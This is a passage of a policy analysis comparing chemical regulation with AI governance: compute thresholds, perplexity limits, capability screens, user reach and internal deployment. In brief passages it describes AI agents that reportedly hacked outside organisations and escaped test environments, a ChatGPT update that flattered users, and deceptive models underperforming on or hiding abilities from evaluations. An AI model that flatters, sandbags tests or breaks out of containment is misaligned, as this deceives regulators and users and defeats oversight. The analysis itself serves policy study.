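Tests also cover only the harms that someone thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the results of its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked positive. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model looked specifically for flattery. Frameworks have the same limitation on a larger scale. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category, and it handles persuasion through other policies.

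Another study in the Commission's collection proposes measuring general ability instead, by combining scores from many benchmarks into a few overall measures and using these to identify the most advanced models. This would identify an efficient model such as R1 regardless of its training compute, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. But a high overall score does not show whether a model can help with a particular weapon, and a specialised biology model might score very badly overall.

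Full capability tests also come late, because they need a nearly finished model. By then the developer has spent the money and may be under pressure to release the model. Its own staff may be using it, and thieves could steal it. After release, new tools and fine-tuning can make the results out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and recommends continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

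Much of the evidence also comes from the company that wants to sell the model. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely show how a company ran its tests or whether it withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and auditors do not yet have the methods to reach either of the top two.

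### The proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

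perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next

Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity avoids some of the problems with compute because it measures the result of training instead of the resources used. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity at little expense throughout training, before the model is ready for a laboratory trial, and without deciding in advance which harms to look for.

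*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. Those models were far below human level at most useful work, so the point where a model overtakes people at predicting text cannot serve as the limit. Companies would have to choose a lower perplexity and find out what models at that level can do. They would also have to agree on the test text and a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently.

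On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. To stay within a limit, for instance, a developer could make its model look weaker by making it worse at predicting text that has little to do with useful work.

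Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions. This can make a model much better at mathematics, programming or long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, with little effect on the agreed measure.

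## Where the comparison between chemicals and AI models holds and fails

Few writers have compared chemical law with AI rules, and those who have mostly looked at registration. In a blog post framed as a thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Leigh Dodds (2020) suggested that companies in fields such as facial recognition and driverless cars should register their systems with a standard set of documents. They would test the systems by agreed protocols and share data and testing costs, as REACH registrants share animal studies. Dodds acknowledged that sharing works best among systems that need similar data, and that there may be few of these. The post mentions volume only in passing.

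In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) cite REACH and its one-tonne threshold as one of four examples of registration in other industries, to show how little AI developers have to report. They propose a national registry that would collect information without licensing anyone. Whether a model had to be registered would depend on its training compute, size or amount of training data, with extra caution for fields such as biotechnology. They would have preferred capability tests but considered those available in 2024 inadequate.

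*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) uses REACH's definitions of research to interpret which AI research the AI Act exempts.

None of these works compares tonnage bands with compute thresholds, and a brief search of the web and research papers found no published work that does so in detail. The comparison below and its conclusions are therefore inferences from the rules themselves.

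### What tonnage and compute stand in for

Tonnage and training compute are similar in that a company can read both from its own records before anyone runs a test. Both also indicate ability to pay, since a company that sells 1,000 tonnes of a substance or buys 10²⁵ FLOP of computing can usually afford some testing. But REACH uses volume as a sign of exposure, and training compute does not indicate exposure, because a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and never let anyone use it.

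Lawmakers use compute to predict what a model can do. According to the AI Act's recitals (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute the most suitable metric currently available for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks. The paper adds that developers can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it, although for now officials largely take the figures on trust.

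Toxicologists make a similar forecast when they predict toxicity from the structure of a molecule. The closest counterparts are therefore these:

| Chemicals | AI models | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity predicted from molecular structure | Training compute | Hazard, before any test |
| Toxicity test | Dangerous-capability test | Hazard, as observed |
| Yearly tonnage | Number of users, or computing spent running the model | Exposure, roughly |
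| Measurements of air, water or blood | Records of what people do with the model | Exposure, as observed |

Annex III to REACH is a better precedent for a compute threshold than the tonnage bands. Under Annex III, a prediction of serious hazard leads to basic tests but does not restrict the substance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends a similarly limited role for compute. It calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

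Compute is still only loosely comparable to chemical structure as a predictor. Structural models predict particular effects, such as damage to genes, whereas compute predicts general ability and does not show whether an AI model is better at virology or at poetry. Structure is also a property of the substance itself, while compute is an input that a developer can use inefficiently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes performance as rising with compute "with occasional surprising leaps", which a threshold is likely to miss.

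Arnot and colleagues found that intake varies enormously between chemicals released at the same rate, which suggests that the number of users may be a poor measure of people's exposure to an AI model's risks. In structural screening, the potency of chemicals in a single class can differ by a factor of ten million, which suggests that models trained with similar amounts of compute may also differ greatly in how hazardous they are.

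A rule that combines compute with capability tests leaves out exposure, because both assess hazard. Compute is used to forecast it, and the tests observe it. REACH roughly covers both parts of risk by combining hazard with volume, which is a proxy for exposure.

### User numbers in the AI Act

The AI Act does take exposure into account. Under Recital 110, systemic risk increases with "model capabilities and model reach", and Annex XIII lets the Commission consider how many businesses and end-users a model has when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk.

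Neither criterion works like a tonnage band, because reaching 10,000 businesses only creates a presumption about one factor in the Commission's decision, and the criterion for end-users has no number. Under the rules for general-purpose models, a developer whose model goes from 10,000 users to 100 million therefore takes on no new duty automatically, whereas the paint company has to produce more data at each tonnage threshold.

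*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, sets out how officials could count users. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only read an article that a model wrote, because counting them would include almost everyone on the internet. Companies that offer access to a model would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests.

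Many people use a model through another company's app. The model's host may see only one customer account, even if the app has a million users, so the app's operator would have to report its number of users too. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts because they do not show how many people use a model, and surveys because people rarely know which version they are using.

Officials would then add up each model's users across all the companies that offer it. Suppose the trigger were 5 million users and ten companies each offered the same open model to 900,000 different people. The model would have 9 million users and exceed the trigger. If each company counted only its own users, as companies count their own tonnes under REACH, none would reach it.

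User numbers matter more for some harms than for others. If a model leads one user in a thousand to believe something false, it misleads about 10 people when it has 10,000 users and about 100,000 when it has 100 million. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with this kind of harm, including political and cultural bias, and consider it almost certain that it is already happening, though it is less severe than a weapon attack. A model does not have to be advanced to cause such harm, so a compute threshold can miss it.

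User numbers are a much weaker guide to the risk that a model will help someone with weapons, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause harm and attackers will look for the model that helps them most. A trigger based on user numbers could therefore complement a compute threshold but not replace it.

A trigger based on reach would also need duties suited to the risks of wide use. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and found that it treated these risks as secondary. Most of the draft's duties were general enough to apply to bias, but others, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, would do little to reduce it. They also warn that a criterion based on reach alone would burden more companies and require regulators to have expertise in social harms as well as security.

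Computing spent running a model is another possible measure of use, but it mixes exposure with hazard. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter. If a million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the total is:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day

A model processes the same total number of tokens whether a million people use 10,000 each or 10,000 people use a million each. In the second case, far fewer people are exposed, but each uses 100 times as much computing, which increasingly affects a model's capabilities and risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. A chemical also does more harm at a higher dose, but selling more of it does not change its hazard classification.

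### Changing capabilities and unsettled tests

A good study of whether a chemical causes cancer stays useful for decades because the chemical does not change. An AI model, however, can gain abilities after it is tested, when users connect it to new tools or train it further. According to the AI Act's recitals, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

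A hazard classification can remain in force until someone produces new evidence, but the result of an AI capability test applies only to the tools, training and computing power used in that test. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their registry entries twice a year. This would catch some changes, but not those that outsiders make to an openly released model without telling anyone.

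Chemical tests are also more standardised than AI tests. REACH lists the required studies, and CLP sets numerical criteria for interpreting many of the results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets the definition. Two developers can therefore mean different things when they report that a model is below their threshold for biological weapons.

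Standard methods let an official tell whether two companies ran the same kind of test, though they do not guarantee consistent results. AI tests also become outdated in a way that toxicity tests do not. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that capability benchmarks for existing models had already become obsolete. A benchmark can no longer separate the leading models once they all get nearly full marks, whereas the 28-day rat study does not become easier for newer chemicals to pass.

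Sharing test results is also harder for AI models. Companies that register the same substance can rely on one set of studies, but no two developers' models are identical. McKernon and colleagues suggest grouping a developer's related models into families and keeping full entries only for the most capable on each measure. This resembles read-across and has the same weakness, because a less capable model in the family may have a dangerous ability that the measures do not cover.

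### How quickly use can grow

The paint company needed several years and a larger plant to go from 0.8 to 120 tonnes of the additive. Each threshold gave it a reason to test before many more people came into contact with the additive, even if some studies were late.

A model can go from no users to millions soon after release, because the developer only has to open access to it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 27 minutes. Nobody has to manufacture the model again, but the copies still need chips to run on, which limits how fast use can grow.

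A trigger based on last month's users could come too late, because a model might pass several thresholds between two reports. Regulators could ask developers to forecast user numbers before release, but a forecast is harder to check than a production record. A trigger based on compute has an advantage because the developer knows the figure before anyone uses the model.

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall every copy. The closest chemical parallel is a very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) substance, which officials can control without proof of toxicity. The same reasoning would support testing a model more thoroughly before an open release than before a release through the developer's own servers, where the developer can still withdraw it.

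### Research exemptions and internal use

An AI model can also cause harm before its developer sells it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both developers how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how their safety practices have changed.

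The incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them, and may use them to write code or help build the next model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 estimate that the most capable internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

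EU law is less clear. Pistillo sets out an argument that the Act applies once a developer builds a general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, even if only its staff use it. But Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model is released or put into service, and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers the question open but thinks these provisions support only limited exceptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

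The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo draws two criteria, scale and purpose, from REACH, which separates small-scale laboratory research from work on products and production processes. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw, to see whether safety training removes it, would probably count as scientific research. Finding a way to use chips more efficiently when training commercial models would not.

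Scale and purpose are both difficult criteria to apply. A limit on scale could exclude valuable research, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is hard to determine because a general discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later. Pistillo leaves open how much weight to give REACH's definitions.

Containment may be the more useful part of the precedent. REACH's lighter rules for laboratory research and intermediates depend on how securely companies handle the substance, whereas the AI Act's research exclusions depend mainly on purpose and timing. The exclusions do not cover tests in real-world conditions, but they set no standard for how securely a developer must isolate a model during other tests. The 2026 incidents suggest that secure isolation matters more than whether the developer intended to sell the model.

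Chemical law can also apply to substances that are never sold. A company that makes more than a tonne of a substance a year for its own use normally has to register it. For accidents, the Seveso III Directive is a closer parallel, because it applies to the dangerous substances a site holds, whether or not the operator sells them.

### Company data, ignorance and the cost of testing

Regulators in both fields depend on the companies they regulate for most of their information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the AI Act's most demanding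 duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

The signatories favour strict enforcement, but experience with chemical regulation supports their concern. Many REACH dossiers have not complied with the rules, even though ECHA can check each one against a list of required studies. The AI Office has no such list, so it may find it harder to see what a developer has left out.

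Officials in both fields also have to decide what to examine before they know what is dangerous. Like a substance without a cancer warning, a model with no known dangerous abilities may never have been thoroughly tested. The uncertainty is greater for AI in one respect. Toxicologists mostly look for established types of harm, such as tumours or birth defects, while *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that more capable models will have dangerous abilities that no earlier model has shown.

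The comparison is weaker for the cost of testing everything. The Commission faced about 30,000 substances when it planned REACH, whereas Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models at or above the AI Act's higher threshold has only 33 entries. Testing every model in that group thoroughly is realistic, especially as their developers have already paid to train them. Below that threshold, the problem looks more like the chemical one. McKernon and colleagues worry about filling a registry with thousands of low-risk models, and anyone with modest computing power can add to the number by modifying an open model.

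## Combining compute thresholds and capability tests on the chemical pattern

Most proposals for regulating advanced AI use training compute to decide which models to test, and test results to decide what developers must do. REACH and CLP use tonnage and hazard in a similar way. The proposals differ in how much they rely on compute, and some critics would drop it altogether.

### Compute as a first filter

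Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold as an "initial filter". Compute is a guide to how well a model predicts text, which is a guide to its capabilities, which are a guide to its risks, and each step adds error. Because compute is such a crude proxy, they conclude that crossing the threshold should mostly trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, while more burdensome and lasting duties should depend on a better measure. For example, a developer might have to guard a large model against theft before testing it, but could relax its security if the tests found nothing dangerous. One of their precedents is the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessment, which begins with a check of whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and moves to a fuller assessment only if it does.

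*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats the threshold as a filter and describes two ways to add capability tests. A law could require them for models above the threshold, or use them to bring some models below it under regulation. The article cites a tiered US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Developers of lower-compute models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would have needed a safety plan and a permit.

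In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers not to use compute alone. They would match the trigger to the purpose of the rule. Ideally, a rule against misuse would depend on tests for the relevant abilities, and a rule about large-scale disruption would depend on how widely people use a model. But compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can estimate before training, so they conclude that it may work best as an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look. They received more than 60 responses to their draft. The respondents who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged significant flaws.

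Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, supports testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those that the tests show to be dangerous. Testing all models would avoid the need for a proxy, but the article argues that it would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk.

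Brundage and colleagues consider which models and companies should undergo outside audits. They define frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, but accept that an imperfect proxy such as compute is often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Any threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so they suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions. They also suggest using several thresholds, any of which would trigger an audit. One would measure general ability and the others particular risks, so a biology model with poor general scores could still be audited.

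### Critics of compute thresholds

Ansari summarises the objections of the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers compute thresholds shortsighted because more training compute does not reliably mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misrepresents the limited role of thresholds in existing rules. Her objection is stronger against a rule that bans large models than against one that requires developers to test them.

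Some proposals for international agreements would ban training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Two would license or monitor training above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷, while the strictest would start monitoring at 10²² and prohibit training above 10²⁴. The ban thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, probably in part because nobody knows how much compute makes a model too dangerous.

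*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to stop very large training runs. It defends compute as the main trigger because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot account for unknown ways a model might fail.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. Its illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules could then cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a company's safety systems. They would also cover the company's smaller models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

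This approach would not cover a dangerous model from a small company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues warn against triggers based on general characteristics such as staff numbers, because a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be trying AI out. A trigger based on AI spending would exclude the huge company, but it could also miss a small company like DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which training one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the company's wider AI activities under the rules.

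### Compute tiers that add tests

The chemical rules suggest several ways to cover models that these proposals might miss. Nobody has tried these methods in the forms described below, so their likely failures are inferences from the chemical evidence and the known weaknesses of AI tests.

An AI law could require more tests as compute rises, much as REACH does as tonnage rises. Above 10²³ FLOP, for instance, a developer might run a few inexpensive benchmarks. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it would add expert tests for dangerous abilities, and above 10²⁶ FLOP it would also fine-tune the model to bring out those abilities and have outsiders repeat the tests.

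The main argument for tiers is the cost of testing relative to training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP and $7 million at 10²⁵. At the same price, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost $70,000. If a full set of tests cost $1 million, an invented figure, it would equal 1.4% of the chip rental cost at 10²⁶ FLOP, 14% at 10²⁵, and 14 times the rental cost at 10²³.

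Tiers have the same weakness as tonnage bands: the smallest models never undergo the most informative tests. Fixed tiers also go out of date. One remedy is to define the top tier relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP would grow each year. A relative threshold makes the regulator's workload more predictable, but it can leave out dangerous models as it rises.

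Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to adjust the threshold. If a developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that had previously taken 10²⁵, officials could lower the threshold to match. This would keep the threshold tied to a level of ability, but Heim and Koessler point out that a falling threshold covers more start-ups and academics. A law with tiers could combine the two methods by lowering the threshold for basic tests as training became more efficient and raising the threshold for the most expensive tests as the largest models used more compute.

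### A cheap screen below the threshold

Annex III to REACH uses an inexpensive prediction of hazard to decide which low-volume substances need fuller tests. A similar screen for AI could apply to models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would report whether it had trained the model on large amounts of biological data or on the outputs of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would run short benchmarks in subjects such as virology and hacking. A worrying answer or score would lead to a full test.

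The question about outputs would help catch distilled models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) tentatively suggests adding a lower compute threshold to allow for extra compute during use. Measuring that extra compute directly would be harder because it would depend on how each customer used the model.

A screen will miss some dangerous models, especially if developers run it themselves and want to pass. They could choose favourable benchmarks or train a model to do badly on them, and a deceptive model might underperform without being trained to. Officials could make this harder by running the benchmarks themselves and keeping some questions secret. They could also run the screen on large models, which would undergo full tests anyway, and see how many of the models found dangerous it had flagged. This would cost little, but a screen that worked on large models might work less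 well on small ones.

### Controls after a dangerous result

CLP applies at any volume, and an AI law could likewise require safeguards for any model that a test shows to give real help with a biological weapon, however little compute its developer used. Such a rule would follow Heim and Koessler's principle that the better measure should determine the safeguards. It would also let officials act on a university's findings about a model that its developer never tested.

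Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties brought a developer under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Chemical companies face a similar incentive, since an extra study can lead to a warning label. The remedy is to keep the duty to test separate from the result. If compute or a screen decides who must test, a developer cannot avoid the test by choosing not to look. Developers that fell below both triggers would still have a reason not to look.

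Lawmakers would also have to define which test results count as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think many of the relevant properties, such as a tendency to deceive, are too poorly understood to write into a trigger. But they think a cautious version might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. The rule could start with a short list of harms, such as help with biological weapons, and add others as the tests improve.

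Testing models one at a time can also miss dangers that arise when people combine them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a powerful AI agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but the two together could be dangerous.

### Lower thresholds for specialised fields

The Seveso III Directive sets a lower threshold for phosgene than for petrol, and the rescinded US executive order similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a lower compute threshold works for biology. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many laboratories. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models,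 and there is less evidence that more compute makes the tools more capable.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery model, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. For tools like this, officials might do better to ignore compute and list the functions that require a test, such as designing toxic molecules. The EPA similarly uses molecular structure to decide which new chemicals need a full review.

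The same article notes that a law would have to say how to treat models trained on mixed data. Seveso's method of adding fractions offers one answer. Suppose the thresholds were 10²⁵ FLOP for general training and 10²³ for biological training, and a developer used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on ordinary text and 7 × 10²² on genetic sequences:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁵ + 7 × 10²² ÷ 10²³ = 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1

The model would need a full test even though it exceeded neither threshold. But nobody has shown that the dangers of general and biological training add up this way, and an inspector would find it hard to check how much compute the developer used on each kind of data.

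### Retesting when a model or its use changes

REACH requires a company to provide more data when its tonnage of a substance passes the next threshold. AI rules could similarly require a developer to retest a model after training it substantially further, giving it new tools or letting it work with less supervision, and before releasing its parameters.

Retesting every version would be impractical because developers change their models constantly. Heim and Koessler recommend repeating the tests periodically and whenever changes amount to a new family of models. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if auditors assumed that a model had no internet access, their conclusion would expire when the developer connected it to the internet.

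The most likely failure is a dispute over what counts as a major change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid part of this problem by having companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and again before any decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Fixed dates are easier to enforce than a definition of a new model, but the reports would miss many changes made by other companies.

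Growth in the number of users should trigger studies of problems such as political bias or emotional dependence, not a repeat of the weapons tests.

### A worked example with 100 models

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and 10 of them exceed the compute threshold. Five of the 100 are dangerous, three above the threshold and two below it. A full test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. These numbers are all invented.

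On average, a regulator finds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 dangerous models if it tests only the 10 large ones, and 5 × 0.8 = 4 if it tests all 100.

Now suppose a screen flags 15 of the 90 small models and catches each dangerous one 70% of the time. The regulator fully tests the 10 large models and the 15 flagged ones:

2.4 + (2 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 2.4 + 1.12 = 3.52

With 25 full tests instead of 100, the regulator finds 88% as many dangerous models as it would by testing them all.

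Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the screen. If screening a model costs 5% as much as a full test, screening all 90 small models costs as much as 4.5 full tests. The 15 follow-up tests bring the total to the equivalent of 19.5 full tests. This finds an extra 1.12 dangerous models, or one for about every 17 full tests. Fully testing all 90 small models instead would require the equivalent of another 70.5 tests and find only 0.48 more, or one for about every 147 additional tests.

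The screen is therefore the best of the three options if finding one more dangerous model is worth between 17 and 147 full tests. The regulator should test only the large models if it is worth less, and every model if it is worth more. The table shows how this range changes with the quality of the screen, assuming the screen always flags 15 models.

| Chance that the screen flags a dangerous small model | Dangerous models found in total | Cost of each extra find, in full tests | Screen is the best option if a find is worth |
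|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.84 | 14 | 14–441 full tests |
| 70% | 3.52 | 17 | 17–147 full tests |
| 50% | 3.20 | 24 | 24–88 full tests |
| 30% | 2.88 | 41 | 41–63 full tests |
| 20% | 2.72 | 61 | Never |

At 20%, the regulator would do better to choose small models at random, which costs about 56 full tests for each dangerous model found. The break-even point is:

minimum useful catch rate = share of models flagged + (cost of a screen ÷ cost of a full test)

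In the example, a screen that flags 15 of the 90 small models must catch at least 15/90 + 5%, or about 22%, of the dangerous ones to be worth using. If it flagged 60, it would need to catch at least 72%, so even the screen that catches 70% would no longer be worth using.

A screen becomes more valuable as training becomes more efficient, because more dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. If only one of the five dangerous models is above the threshold, testing only the models above it finds 0.8 dangerous models on average. Adding the 70% screen raises that average to 3.04.

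No screen can make up for a weak full test. Even if the regulator fully tests all 100 models, it has only a 33% chance of finding all five dangerous ones (0.8⁵). With the 70% screen, improving the full test from 80% to 90% would raise the average number found from 3.52 to 3.96, a bigger gain than would come from improving the screen from 70% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that errors in the screen and the full test are independent. But a model that hides an ability from the screen may hide it from the full test too. Regulators also do not know how many dangerous models exist, so they cannot calculate the catch rate directly.

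### The burden on small developers

Transformer's warning about start-ups concerns full tests for every model, and a short screen would cost much less. But in the example, only 1.4 of the 15 flagged models are dangerous on average, so nearly 14 developers would pay for full tests of harmless models. For a small company, the test could cost more than training the model.

A fund run by regulators or a levy on the industry could pay for full tests of flagged small models, so their developers would not have to. Brundage and colleagues list both as possible ways to pay auditors, partly because auditors may favour clients who pay them directly. If the developers of the 10 large models shared the cost of the 15 extra tests, each would pay for 1.5 tests on top of its own. They might object to subsidising competitors, but they could afford the tests more easily than the small models' developers could.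 Quick exemptions would also help when officials could see that a flag was a mistake.

### Models designed to fall just below a threshold

A company can also avoid a test by keeping a model's compute just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit uncertainty about what counts as training compute, such as whether failed runs or compute used to generate training data should be included. Ansari cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a smaller model, and using more compute when the model answers.

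Heim and Koessler reply that a developer that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model, so it gains little by staying below the threshold. This is a good answer for a developer that cuts a training run short, but not for one that trains its model on a stronger model's outputs.

Tiers and screens make avoidance less rewarding. A company that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still have to pass the screen, which could include questions about the methods on Ansari's list. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to monitor computing below the threshold for signs that a developer has split or outsourced a training run. Transformer suggests extending the rule to models with capabilities similar to those at the threshold, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge".

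A developer could also divide its work among several companies. REACH would be a poor model here because it counts each legal person's tonnage separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking law, which has tests for whether several companies are under common control.

### Openly released models

A rule that requires safeguards at any level of compute is hardest to enforce after a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Ansari notes that controls outside the model can still work, so a hosting site could remove the model and a cloud company could refuse to run it. Neither could stop someone who has a copy and enough chips to run it themselves.

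Regulators therefore have to act before release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some duties. In the 100-model example, suppose developers plan to release 30 of the 90 small models openly, including one of the two dangerous ones. The regulator fully tests all 30 and screens the other 60, of which 10 are flagged. It then fully tests those 10 and the 10 large models, which brings the total to 50 full tests. On average, it finds 3.76 dangerous models: 2.4 among the large models, 0.8 among the small open ones and 0.56 among the flagged ones.

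That is only 0.24 more than with the screen alone, and it takes twice as many full tests. After subtracting the 30 screens saved, the regulator does the equivalent of about 98 more full tests for each additional dangerous model found. The extra testing makes sense only if an open release of a dangerous model would do far more harm than a release the developer could withdraw.

Rules in one country also cannot stop people from downloading models published in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that if dangerous abilities became common in models well behind the frontier, strict limits on owning and using those models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They see a stronger case for governments to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using the most advanced AI models.
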